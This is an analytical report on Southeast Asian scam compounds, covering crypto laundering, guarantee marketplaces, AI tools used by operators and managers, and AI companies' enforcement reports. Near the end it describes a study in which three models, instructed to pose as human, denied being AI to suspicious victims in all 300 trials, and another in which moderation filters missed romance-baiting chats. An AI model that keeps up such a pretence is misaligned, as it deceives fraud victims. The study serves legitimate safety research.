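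Syndicates can avoid part of this by keeping the money in crypto. They can already use crypto to buy software and laundering services, pay some workers and buy trafficked people from other compounds. But local cooks and cleaners probably want cash or an ordinary bank payment, and Amerhauser and Thill believe that bribes are mostly paid in cash. Even without AI, a syndicate will need fewer dealers as more of its suppliers accept Tether.

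The largest known case of alleged scam money staying in crypto is the US action against Chen Zhi, founder and chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. In October 2025, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Chen with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering, accusing him of directing forced-labour compounds across Cambodia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds*. They also sued to keep about 127,271 bitcoin. According to Blockworks' *DOJ seeks forfeiture of more than $14B in bitcoin*, the coins came from "unhosted" wallets under Chen's control, meaning that no exchange held the coins for him.

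The seized bitcoin was valued at about $15 billion, but that figure does not measure what victims lost. Bitcoin traded at around $10,000 for part of 2020, and at that price the same coins would have been worth $1.3 billion. Comparing the seizure with estimates of what compounds earn requires knowing when the coins arrived.

Prosecutors allege that Chen kept diagrams of how the crypto moved, through techniques that blocmates' *$15 Billion Bitcoin Seized* calls "spraying" and "funneling". These are presumably the same splitting and regathering that motorcades do. Newsday reported that some of the proceeds allegedly went on yachts, jets and a Picasso. Such purchases usually involve dealers, companies and registered owners, which a syndicate with its own businesses may be able to supply itself. The US Treasury's sanctions treat Chen, close associates and the group's core commercial interests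 as one criminal organisation (Money Laundering News, 2025). If the allegations are right, Prince Group did for itself much of what smaller companies have to pay others to do.

### Guarantee marketplaces

Guarantee marketplaces are online markets, usually on Telegram, that hold a buyer's payment in escrow until the seller has delivered. They exist because a scammer who pays a stranger for 50 bank accounts and gets nothing cannot sue. A commentary published by RUSI, a British security think tank, reduces a scammer's needs to people to target, the means to contact and deceive them, and a way to move the money, all of which these markets sell.

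Huione Guarantee became the best known of these marketplaces. It belonged to Huione Group, a Phnom Penh financial conglomerate that also owned a payments company and a crypto exchange. UNODC's 2024 report describes an unnamed group whose details fit Huione, including a branch in Myanmar's Kokang region and a crypto subsidiary registered in Poland. The marketplace ran one central Telegram channel and thousands of smaller groups, which merchants paid to open. It claimed to know nothing about its customers' business and to guarantee only that one side got the goods and the other the money. Most active merchants openly marketed to fraud companies, and the largest share of them sold laundering and underground banking, including hundreds of motorcades. Others sold stolen data, fake investment apps and face-swapping software.

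A smart contract can automate part of an escrow service by holding the deposit, but it can't check whether a bank account in Canada works or whether a courier turned up with the cash. When buyer and seller disagree, both have to accept someone's ruling. An AI agent might collect the evidence, but its ruling would count only if the marketplace behind it had the money to pay and a reason to be fair.

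Because of these markets, a fraud company no longer needs many departments. UNODC's *Inflection Point* report of April 2025 described Huione Guarantee as a one-stop shop for criminals, according to Shenawy (2025), in *UN: Transnational Cybercrime in Southeast Asia Hits Record High*. By July 2026, the agency was describing crime groups across the region that share suppliers. UNODC's regional representative, Delphine Schantz, said in AML Intelligence's *New UNODC report reveals scale of South-East Asia's ever more interconnected criminal economy* that these groups work in several illegal markets at once, "relying on the same service streams". UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, finds that the syndicates also increasingly provide services to other criminals.

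Compounds already buy many of the services on sale, but they have kept the conversations with victims in-house. If someone starts selling a good enough substitute for the operators who hold those conversations, buyers will already have a market and a safe way to pay. Small crews would gain most, because they could rent both the conversations and the laundering.

### What happened when marketplaces closed

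One of the first large markets of this kind that UNODC observed was Fully Light Guarantee, which had more than 350,000 users and belonged to a conglomerate run by a militia in Kokang. Rival forces defeated the militia in January 2024. Similar markets seem to have absorbed most of the business quickly, and the one that fits Huione's description had grown to over 820,000 users by that autumn. (These are Telegram accounts, so they will include duplicates and probably some police officers.)

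Huione's closure is better documented, because the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) followed it for a year. In *Definition of Huione Group*, a proposed rule, FinCEN (2026) recounts that the marketplace changed its name to Haowang Guarantee in October 2024, after bad press, and announced in December that it was buying a stake in a rival called Tudou Guarantee. In May 2025 FinCEN found Huione to be a primary money-laundering concern and proposed cutting it off from US banks. Telegram then reportedly banned the marketplace, which announced that it would close and sent its customers to Tudou, the rival it had bought into. Writing that summer, Amerhauser and Thill cite the tracing firm Elliptic's observation that Huione was still operating and that its transactions had hardly declined.

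The payments company was harder to replace. Cambodia's central bank had withdrawn Huione Pay's licence by March 2025. In June a company called H-Pay got a licence, and by November its signs hung on Huione Pay's headquarters and several branches. The administrators of one compound, #8 Park, made payment through H-Pay compulsory. FinCEN concludes from this, and from evidence it has not published, that H-Pay is Huione Pay under another name. But in December 2025 H-Pay's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and a notice on the headquarters door offered them a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". In April 2026 the central bank reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence too.

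The marketplace could move because its customers needed only a new Telegram link. A payments company holds its customers' deposits, so they lose money when it changes its name and cannot pay. The bank run suggests that targeting the trust between criminals works better than targeting the channels where they meet, although one case can't establish this. FinCEN expects more replacements, and its proposed rule would cover any "successor entity". The agency had no data on how often one might appear, so its cost estimate assumed a 50% chance each year.

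### Can AI get past identity checks?

If mules are scarce because banks and exchanges want to see a real person, a convincing fake person could replace them. Many firms now check new customers remotely by comparing a photo of an identity document with live video of a face, and software that swaps or generates faces threatens these checks.

The evidence that criminals use deepfakes to get past identity checks is thin and mostly from 2024. UNODC counted over 600% more mentions of deepfakes in July 2024 than in February on Telegram markets serving Southeast Asian crime groups. Some of the sellers specialised in getting customers past identity checks. UNODC's report also cites Sumsub, which found that deepfake incidents in Asia and the Pacific rose by 1,530% between 2022 and 2023, and iProov, which found that one kind of face-swap attack rose by 704% from the first half of 2023 to the second.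 Both companies sell identity checks, so they see many attacks but also profit from alarm about them.

All three figures are growth rates, and a rate that high usually means the starting number was small. The first counts advertising and talk, and the other two count attacks that the companies noticed. None measures how often someone opened an account with a faked face. The same report found that deepfake video was still so poor in 2024 that fraud companies preferred human stand-ins on calls to victims. A recorded identity check may be easier to fool than a suspicious person on a long call, and the software has improved a great deal since then.

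Launderers were still paying for real people's bank accounts and identity cards. In 2024, the marketplace that resembles Huione sold "first hand" accounts at Western banks, and advertisers displayed sets of bank cards with matching national identity cards. If cheap, reliable fakes had become available, the price of these packages should have fallen. A record of those prices since 2024 would be better evidence than any count of deepfake mentions, because prices reflect what buyers will pay.

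Faked identities would also solve only part of the problem, because a bank can still close an account with unusual activity and a generated face can't collect cash. At best, AI might reduce the number of people who open accounts, but launderers would still need people to carry cash and own the houses.

### What tracing misses

Estimates of Huione's business vary more than tenfold. *FinCEN Designates Cambodia-Based Huione Group a 'Primary Money Laundering Concern'* (2025) reports that US officials believe Huione laundered around $4 billion in criminal proceeds. Shenawy reports that UNODC's *Inflection Point* estimated that more than $24 billion had passed through the group's marketplace. UNODC's report from the previous autumn estimated total trading of $49 billion to $64 billion for the whole group, which it did not name, including legal business. Amerhauser and Thill attribute the same $49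 billion to the marketplace alone and describe the payments as apparently "mostly illicit".

These figures measure different things. The $4 billion is closest to what officials could connect to particular crimes, so it is a minimum for the criminal money. The larger totals include ordinary customers' money and may count the same money more than once as it circulates. The $49 billion and $64 billion totals differ because the tracing firms identified different sets of addresses.

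Launderers can also make addresses harder to identify. Some exchanges now share wallets run by an outside provider, so the ledger shows several businesses' money as one pool. Transfers between these businesses may appear only in the provider's private records. UNODC warns that police can send their requests to the wrong company as a result.

Cash payments and underground bankers' settlements with partners abroad leave no entry to trace, so tracing gives a lopsided picture of the trade. For example, the finding that stablecoins featured in up to 70% of crypto scam transactions in 2023 does not cover victims who paid by bank transfer to a mule who then withdrew banknotes. Tracing also rarely exposes the people who profit most, as Amerhauser and Thill found.

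The ledger is also of limited use for predicting which jobs AI will take, because it records the amount and time of each transfer but not whether a person or a program ordered it. Counts of accounts and arrests are the only guide to how many people work in laundering, and police make arrests where they have jurisdiction, which is seldom where the gateway companies are.

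## AI tools already used inside the compounds

By 2025, scam companies were using AI every day, mostly to help operators write and to help managers monitor them. People still carried on the weeks of conversation with victims. Researchers learned this by interviewing insiders, taking apart software that scammers bought, and studying records that a trafficked worker smuggled out. Blockchain records show what a company paid, but not which programs its staff used.

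### What 34 insiders reported

From late 2024 into 2025, Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews. All 34 insiders interviewed in this period said their operations used ChatGPT daily, and 30 mentioned reaching it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Companies strictly forbade the use of Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

At least 26 of the 34 participants reported the use of language tools, which met the researchers' 75% threshold for calling a practice "routine". After weeks of training, operators copied text into ChatGPT to rewrite rough drafts in a chosen tone, translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian, or draft a reply from the chat so far, then pasted the result back.

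Other uses were still pilots, which the researchers called "emerging" because fewer than 35% reported them, or 11 people at most. In some pilots, a model wrote many variations of the "wrong number" greeting, or managers circulated prompts that had worked well. In others, one operator used a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a company that had automated the whole Line. The researchers also write that automation of the Hook and the early part of the Line grew over the previous year, but they give no counts by date, so how fast it grew is unknown.

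All 34 insiders reported that ChatGPT was in daily use where they worked, but they were not a random sample, and the paper does not report how many companies they came from. They might all have worked for the same six companies, for example. In a random sample, the same result would mean with 95% confidence that at least 92% of insiders worked where ChatGPT was in daily use.

A former compound worker named Okindo called ChatGPT "the most-used AI tool" in a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal, *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025). Okindo's job was to pose as a wealthy investor and write to real estate agents found on property websites. The bosses wanted at least two agents a day to pay a deposit, but Okindo approached only dozens each week. If "dozens" meant 60, nearly one in four would have had to pay to meet the target, so ChatGPT had evidently not made it realistic.

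The finding that nobody had automated the Line is weaker than it looks. If 5% of companies had done so, there would still be about a 17% chance that none of 34 insiders from 34 different companies came from one of them. More importantly, a company that had replaced its operators would have few former operators to interview, so survivor testimony tends to describe companies that still need many people.

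In the large compounds of 2025, an operator who pasted a conversation into ChatGPT and sent back the draft wrote little herself. To replace her, a syndicate would have had to connect the model to the messaging account and rely on it for the rest of her job. Insiders described syndicates with software teams and AI specialists, which could probably have made that connection. The insiders gave cost as the main reason it had not happened.

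Ari Redbord of the crypto-tracing firm TRM Labs suggests in Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) that scams may stop needing human scammers. UNODC expects something similar, but both are forecasts. The insiders described AI helping human scammers and starting to take over some of their work on the opening messages.

### What two software suites were built to do

Programs sold to scam companies are better evidence of what the companies want from software than ChatGPT use is, because ChatGPT is a general product. For *Deceptive by Design* (2026), the Washington nonprofit C4ADS worked with the Associated Press (AP) to interview scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines, then investigated two sets of tools the scammers used.

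KT Smart Translation, found in Myanmar, lets a user log in to social media accounts on 14 platforms and write to people in over 100 languages. Scammers in the Philippines used 007TG, a suite of 13 products for contacting large numbers of people anonymously. C4ADS focused on two of them: SCRM Champion, which shows conversations from 15 platforms on one screen, and CloudSeven, which lets an employer monitor employees' computers.

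C4ADS downloaded some of the tools and examined their code to see which AI models they call. It could read only the front end of KT and CloudSeven, the part that runs on the user's machine, and SCRM Champion's code was encrypted. It therefore also used the companies' websites, a list of outside services that SCRM Champion published, and a 2024 advertisement for a freelance engineer to build that program. The table separates these kinds of evidence.

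| Function | Program | What C4ADS had to go on | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | KT | Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and Papago built into the program | How many of the languages scammers used |
| Role-play help | KT | A GPT-4 chatbot that retains what the user tells it about a profession | That scammers used it to pose as experts |
| Automated replies | SCRM Champion | Advertised features; OpenAI on its published list of services | How many replies went out with nobody reading them |
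| Handover of victims | SCRM Champion | The engineer's job advertisement and the product's own marketing | Whether AI did it, and whether scammers relied on it |
| Reports on workers | CloudSeven | Code for calling over 20 AI models; advertised features | Whether the monitoring program used any of those models |

The evidence is strongest for translation, which is also the least novel use. Google Translate and DeepL are both older than ChatGPT, so scam companies could have written to people in dozens of languages without a chatbot. ChatGPT probably mainly improved the tone of the messages.

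The role-play bot has a clearer connection to language models. A user can give it information about an industry, which it keeps for later answers. C4ADS thinks this lets people with little education play technical roles, though they could already do so with more preparation. Fortune (2025) describes a Philippine operation, raided in March 2024, whose workers posed as a senior employee of China's state oil company and sold crude oil futures from a script. The bot might save a company from having to write such a script, or answer a question the script doesn't cover. It would then do some of the work of the senior staff who write playbooks, while the operator would still talk to the victim.

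The handover feature matches the division of labour that insiders described. The job advertisement called for users to be able to see whether a colleague had already contacted someone, and to share and export their contacts. The marketing promised automatic transfers and follow-ups. A sales department would want the same features. C4ADS concludes that scammers can use the system to pass victims to one another. That is true, but the advertisement shows only what the company wanted an engineer to build.

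The C4ADS summary claims more than its analysis supports. The summary describes CloudSeven as using more than 20 AI models to generate reports on employees. In the body of the study, C4ADS explains that a separate program monitors employees, and that it could not determine which models that program uses, "if any". It also attributes the analysis of victims' emotions to SCRM Champion, while the summary appears to credit CloudSeven. C4ADS saw the means of calling many models and a claim on a website, but did not see AI surveillance in the code.

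The code also does not show that the programs were meant for criminals. Their makers presented them as tools for Chinese businesses selling abroad, and Alibaba Cloud listed SCRM Champion and CloudSeven in its digital marketplace. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* acknowledges that the software has legitimate uses. C4ADS suspects that the developers deliberately targeted scammers, because they sold through Telegram, took cryptocurrency and helped users get around platforms' restrictions. This suspicion is reasonable, and KT's hidden ownership strengthens it. But the direct evidence of fraud comes from scammers who said they used the programs and from payments traced to scam networks.

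C4ADS's findings also date from 2025. It finished its work around the time 007TG shut down, in December of that year, and the models it names include GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. A program designed to switch between 20 models could presumably add a better one with little effort, so the limits on 007TG's customers in 2025 are a poor guide to what similar customers can do now.

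### One worker and 50,000 targets

The Associated Press' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a worker using one of these programs. It comes from an investigation by AP and FRONTLINE, a documentary series on the US broadcaster PBS. The article's analysis of the AI tools is the one AP did with C4ADS, so the two publications count as one finding about the software, to which AP added new evidence about its use. AP's *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* lists interviews with three dozen current and former scammers and 58 victims, and tens of thousands of leaked files.

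*Incident 1588* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, reports that traffickers forced Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, to use KT at Tai Chang, a scam compound in Myanmar. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean woman, and had four days to make each victim fall in love. He told the Associated Press that he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles on a typical shift. The records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month.

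That is roughly 1,700 people a day, or one about every 35 seconds of a 16-hour shift. Koorimannil could perhaps have pasted greetings at that speed if he did nothing else, but he was also holding more than 100 conversations. So software must have sent most of the first messages, unless other people sent them on his behalf.

He could have talked to only a small share of the 50,000 people he targeted. If all 100 conversations were new every day, he talked to about 6% of them in a month. But the four-day deadline suggests that he kept some people for several days. If every conversation lasted the full four days, he could take on only 25 new people a day, or 750 in a month, which is 1.5% of the total. The other 98.5% would have received an opening message and perhaps an automatic reply, or never answered.

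By the same arithmetic, he did not need an AI agent to run the conversations. With 100 people and 16 hours, he had nearly ten minutes a day for each person. If reading a translated message and sending a translated reply took two minutes, he could manage almost five exchanges a day with everyone. That would be exhausting, but it is possible with the copy-and-paste help that the 34 insiders described. His case fits their account, in which first contact is automated and a human operator then takes over with AI assistance.

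The automated part may not have involved AI either. Philippine police found bulk-messaging equipment in 2023, and one of the 007TG products was advertised as sending messages in batches with a single click. C4ADS doesn't mention bulk messaging among KT's functions, so Tai Chang may have used something else for the opening messages. A language model can vary the wording so that a platform's filters are less likely to flag the messages, but software could send 1,700 identical greetings long before language models existed.

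The 50,000 figure may overstate how many people Koorimannil contacted. AP does not explain what counts as targeting someone, and the records might include people on a list whom nobody ever messaged, or profiles that he shared with colleagues. The figure also covers only one worker. If all 261 operators in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped had worked at his rate, they would have targeted 13 million people a month and often contacted each other's victims. Avoiding such overlap may be why 007TG wanted a feature that showed whether a colleague had already contacted someone.

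Translation software lets compounds use operators who don't speak their victims' languages. Koorimannil spoke to AP in Malayalam, his native language. His "clients" included a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a port officer in Argentina and a building painter in Germany. It would be hard to hire one person who spoke all their languages. The Philippine compound raided in 2024 matched operators to victims by language, which translation software makes unnecessary.

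Translation software has taken over a task that used to require a bilingual worker, but it need not reduce the number of workers. C4ADS points out that companies can now recruit people regardless of the languages they speak, which gives traffickers more people to choose from. If that makes captive labour easier to obtain, translation software could delay the point at which companies prefer AI agents to workers. Recruiters have also started using AI. OpenAI published AI-generated images that one scam network used to advertise jobs in Cambodia, and banned the accounts involved.

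Koorimannil's clients also had surprisingly modest means. They included a student and a security guard, although operators are supposed to drop people without money. Perhaps he would have dropped them later, or they seemed lonely enough to be worth the time. The company may also be able to afford to pursue people it would once have ignored, because a first message costs almost nothing and software handles the language.

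### Faces on video calls

Operators sometimes have to prove that they look like their photographs. Gressel and colleagues list brief "verification" calls using a swapped face among the routine uses of AI.

The "routine" label applies to synthetic media as a whole, which includes face swaps, altered voices, and AI-generated material that keeps a persona consistent across platforms. At least 26 of the 34 insiders reported something in that category, but it is unclear how many had seen a face swap.

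These accounts seem at odds with UNODC's 2024 report, in which companies still preferred human stand-ins. The interviews started around the time that report came out and continued into 2025, so the software may have improved in between. The insiders' calls may also differ from those in the report. The insiders described short calls, and a ten-second call to say good morning is much easier to fake than a long conversation with a suspicious person.

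With face-swapping software, a company no longer needs to find someone who resembles the photographs, but a person still has to talk and react on the call. Companies that have the software therefore still pay people, called "AI models", to do this. Automating the call completely would require a generated person who can hold a live conversation, and neither the interviews nor C4ADS's analysis includes a case of that.

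Companies also seem to get face-swapping separately from the rest of their software. None of the 13 products that C4ADS describes in the 007TG suite does it, but vendors on the guarantee marketplaces did sell it. An AI agent that took over the Line would have to use such a program at the right moment or pass the victim to a person for the video call.

### Software that watches the workers

In Koorimannil's compound, supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks while he worked. The AI Incident Database reports that KT also monitored his performance and that he was beaten for poor results. He paid 500,000 rupees, about $5,300, for his release.

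The two suites let managers monitor staff. According to its maker, CloudSeven took screenshots of employees' desktops at random moments, recorded their hours and produced AI-generated reports on their behaviour. SCRM Champion recorded conversations, reported on performance and tracked changes of mood in the replies, from which a manager could judge whether a victim was warming to the operator. KT could translate any chat log into Chinese, so a Chinese-speaking boss could check what a worker had written in Spanish. C4ADS found the translation services in KT's code, but had to rely mainly on advertising for information about the AI reports.

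Watching operators is a large part of a team leader's job, and this software does some of it. Before it existed, somebody had to read the chats or stand behind the operators, and a leader who could not read Spanish had to trust someone who could. With automatic reports, one leader could supervise more operators.

Few jobs are at stake. If reports allowed each leader to run two teams, the Myanmar division could do without about 11 of its estimated 22 leaders, less than 4% of its 300 staff. It would still have 261 operators.

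AI that analyses workers therefore does nothing to free them, and probably makes their situation worse. A manager with a daily ranking can pick out the weakest performers for punishment without having to notice them. People still have to carry out the punishments and answer operators' questions.

In these compounds, software had taken over part of the supervision while trafficked workers were still typing the messages, which doesn't fit the expectation that AI will replace the lowest-paid work first. This order makes sense for the companies because a mistaken report about a worker does them little harm, while a mistaken message can lose a victim. Companies also bought this software to control hundreds of unwilling workers, so demand for it should fall if AI agents ever take over the conversations.

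### What the buyers of these tools took in

TRM Labs followed blockchain payments for AP to examine whether AI had made fraud much more profitable. It found that scammers who bought these tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026) reports that wallet records linked the 007TG suite to at least four known scam networks, which together received at least $75 million. The earliest payments connecting the suite to the networks date from about April 2024, and the activity continued until December 2025. According to the entry, the evidence does not show how much of the money was due to 007TG.

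Seventy-five million dollars is a small sum for this industry. Split evenly among the four networks over those 21 months, it comes to about $29,000 a day each, which is what 84 operators would bring in at the $350 a day USIP assumed. The networks may be much larger, since $75 million is a minimum and tracers rarely find every wallet. Nobody can say whether the software made the networks' workers more productive without knowing how many there were.

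The total also has no comparison group. Measuring the effect of AI would require the takings of similar groups that did not buy the tools. Even then, a higher figure for the buyers would prove little. Suppose a company with 500 operators buys the software, a company with 50 does not, and every operator in both brings in $350 a day. The buyer takes in $175,000 a day and the other company $17,500, a tenfold difference that the software did not cause. Larger companies have more reason to buy software for managing conversations and staff, so a real comparison would probably find something similar.

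Success can also come before the purchase. A company that has just had a good year has money for new tools, and one about to expand will want them. Tracers are also more likely to know about big networks, because more victims report them and more investigators look for them. A small crew that paid for the same software from an unfamiliar wallet would be missing from the total. The wallets may also hold money unrelated to those conversations, such as proceeds of other frauds or illegal gambling.

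A better test would compare the same networks' takings per operator before and after they bought the tools. The closure of 007TG in December 2025 might allow the reverse test, because its customers did not choose when they lost access. If the AI functions were valuable, the customers' income should have dropped. The company blamed hackers for the shutdown, and C4ADS could not establish the real reason.

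The guarantee marketplace Tudou almost stopped trading on its public Telegram groups in the same month. A network that lost both its scam software and its usual place to find launderers might earn less for either reason. Customers could also have moved to KT or another competitor within days. A fall in income would therefore be hard to interpret, but steady income would be more useful because it would suggest that the 007TG tools had mattered little or were easy to replace.

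National loss figures have the same problem on a larger scale. C4ADS notes that the fraud losses Americans reported rose from $5.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2024, and that the spread of AI coincided with more reports of fraud. But ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so scammers had no such chatbot for roughly the first half of that period. Over the same years, the compounds took in tens of thousands of new workers, which would have raised losses even without AI.

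## What AI companies see and what their safeguards miss

When an operator pastes a victim's message into ChatGPT, OpenAI receives a copy, so it can see some of the compounds' work as it happens. Survivors have to describe that work from memory, and blockchain tracers see only the payments. Since February 2025, OpenAI has described scam networks it banned in enough detail to match most of their activity to jobs in a compound.

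### OpenAI's cases from 2025

The accounts in OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) appeared to be in Cambodia, and their users mostly wrote in Chinese. The users were doing an operator's job, which for the Hook meant generating replies to strangers' posts on Facebook, X and Instagram. The posts were often about golf, and the posters were usually men over 40, many of whom worked in medicine. More often, the users translated what looked like ongoing chats into Japanese or English and back. Sometimes they supplied a persona's education, job and hobbies and asked for a reply in the voice of a flirtatious young woman.

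Accounts in the same group also translated messages that urged victims to transfer money and explained why a withdrawal required a fee, which is closers' work. Closers may have been using ChatGPT as operators did, or the group may have been too new to separate the two jobs, since Meta traced related activity to a recently opened compound. OpenAI could also see failures, which loss statistics leave out. Some targets told the scammer to leave them alone, and some of the public comments got no response.

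In June 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a probable task scam from Cambodia, in which victims pay to unlock earnings from trivial online work. The networks in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), published that October, probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and did a wider range of jobs. Staff at a Myanmar centre used ChatGPT for personnel and finance work, such as organising schedules, allocating desks and dormitory places, and managing accounts. Some users there also asked about the criminal penalties for online scamming.

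One Cambodian network used AI to do the work of both scriptwriters and operators. It generated life stories for invented investment experts, then pasted in targets' messages so that the AI could reply as those experts. Another network sent bulk texts to American numbers, inviting people into WhatsApp groups where about six members seemed to be discussing their investments. The scammers had translated the whole discussion from Chinese in one block, so one worker could presumably have posted as all of these members.

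OpenAI judged that most of these networks were adding AI to methods they already used. It also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. At a ratio of three, six million checks a month would imply two million requests from scammers. But 100,000 operators each making ten requests a day, which is few for someone translating dozens of conversations, would make 30 million. Unless OpenAI was counting whole conversations, or the real ratio was far below three, it was recognising only a small part of the compounds' use of ChatGPT.

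### A dating agency with an automated receptionist

The most automated network OpenAI has described very probably operated from Cambodia and ran a fake dating and escort service for Indonesian men. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) calls it "Date Bait". Workers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted and then sent him to Telegram.

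On Telegram, some of the messages to the man came from people using ChatGPT and others from software that called OpenAI's models. The conversation became increasingly romantic and sexual. Once he trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to pay for a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last. The scammers called their final demand the "kill".

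So a chatbot did the Hook, people and software did the trust building together, and a person with AI help did the closing. Managers used ChatGPT as well. It produced daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and the amount to aim for at the end, and it translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. (One user who asked it for tax advice gave "scammer" as an occupation.)

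This case involved more automation than insiders had described to Gressel and colleagues. No insider reported a fully automated Line, and one said that bots sent the greetings and "real people took over when they replied". At Date Bait, software kept messaging targets after they replied and into the trust building. But OpenAI calls the operation semi-automated and does not say what share of the Telegram messages went out without anyone reading them.

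Date Bait's Line was also much easier to automate than romance baiting's. The men had come looking for a service and expected to deal with a receptionist, so nobody had to sustain a friendship for two months. The sums seem to have been smaller too. OpenAI reproduces a demand for 20.5 million rupiah, which it converts to $12,000, but at roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar it is about $1,200. A syndicate can more readily risk a clumsy chatbot on a man who might pay $1,200 than on one who might pay $100,000. The case is good evidence that a syndicate will partly automate a short fraud involving small sums, but weak evidence about the long fraud that the insiders described.

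OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. It bases this on what the scammers typed, which it could not verify.

The same report describes a second network, also probably in Cambodia, that posed as law firms offering to recover money for scam victims. Its members mostly used ChatGPT to translate private messages, as operators do. They also forged documents, including a New York bar membership card, which is a job for a materials team.

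### Later reports from 2026

A tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to its next large case, a network in or around the Cambodian town of Poipet. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the network ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. Its members used ChatGPT to do operators' work, holding long romantic conversations under false identities, and to generate images of passports, legal notices and trading screens. They also used it to record workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, so ChatGPT was helping to run the system that keeps operators from leaving. OpenAI mentions no automated chatbot in this network, but one network isn't enough to show whether Date Bait was an exception.

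Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published less about compounds. A report by Anthropic (2025) described a romance scam bot that ran on AI models, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a network of fake dating apps. The 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and none of its fraud cases involved the company's strongest models. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new and warns that they are not typical, so they don't show how common such bots are.

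Meta sees the accounts that scammers use to reach people. *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) reports that the company removed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres in 2025. That is about 36 for each of the 300,000 workers in the usual estimate, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a joint operation with police and other companies in May 2026 that removed 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups and contributed to 63 arrests. SpaceX cut off thousands of the satellite internet kits that compounds relied on.

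Meta also concludes that AI has not automated fraud from end to end. The obstacles it names are setting up financial entities that can receive money, moving and laundering the proceeds, and creating accounts on platforms that are experienced at detecting scripts. None of these is the operator's main job, so a syndicate could automate every conversation with victims and still fit Meta's description. In a separate chapter on AI security, Meta makes the more relevant remark that it had not yet seen criminals and other adversaries use AI agents extensively at scale.

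### Can a victim get the model to admit it is an AI?

AI companies expect their models to acknowledge being AI when someone asks. To test this, Gressel and colleagues wrote instructions telling a conversational agent to pose as a human, and gave them to three models current in 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. They wrote five questions a suspicious victim might ask, ranging from "Are you a bot?" to a complaint that using AI to deceive people is unethical. They put each question to each model 20 times, in separate sessions, and the models kept up the pretence in all 300 replies.

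There were no admissions in 100 trials of each model, so the true rate for each model under those instructions is probably below 3%. The result does not cover other instructions or later models. The researchers got round the safeguard without an elaborate trick, so an ordinary scammer could probably have done the same.

Even a model that always told the truth would make a difference only in scams where software sends replies that no person checks. An operator who pastes a victim's question into ChatGPT and gets an honest answer will not send it. Disclosure is therefore a defence against AI that replaces scam workers, but it does almost nothing about AI that assists them, which is the use insiders described.

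### Why friendly messages pass the filters

The second test used three message-screening tools that developers can add to their own products. For ethical reasons, Gressel and colleagues used generated chats rather than send real scam conversations to outside companies. GPT-4.1 wrote 250 romance-baiting chats, each covering seven days of the Hook and Line with 30 to 50 turns a day. It worked from themes in a real playbook, such as flattery, invented tragedies and plans for a shared future. GPT-4.1 then checked the chats, and three human experts reviewed 40% of them. The researchers also generated 250 tax scams, 250 e-commerce scams and 250 ordinary chats.

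They ran the filters on each message separately and counted a conversation as flagged if any message triggered the filter. The table shows the share of conversations flagged.

| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective API (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
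| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers then read the flagged romance-baiting chats and found that every flag was a false alarm, so none of the filters had correctly identified a romance-baiting chat. OpenAI's tool, for instance, had labeled a message fondly teasing someone about their awkwardness as harassment.

OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of romance-baiting chats, 47 times the rate for ordinary chats. Length alone could explain this gap if the ordinary chats were much shorter, because a longer chat gives the tool more chances to make a mistake. If the tool wrongly flagged one message in about 1,350, a seven-day chat of 280 messages would have an 18.8% chance of at least one false alarm, and a chat of five or six messages would have a 0.4% chance.

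Llama Guard did well on tax scams because a demand for immediate payment under threat of arrest looks like a crime on its own. In romance baiting, a scammer reminds someone to eat lunch or asks about their day, in the same words an affectionate partner would use. These messages are part of a fraud because the sender has a false identity and intends to ask for money a month later, and a filter can't detect either fact from a single message. OpenAI's and Google's tools mainly check for abusive language, so they missed the tax scams as well.

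Reading the whole conversation would help, but perhaps not enough during the Line. A closer using a different account may ask for money weeks later, so a provider whose model wrote only the friendly part would still see just two people getting on well.

### What the tests left out

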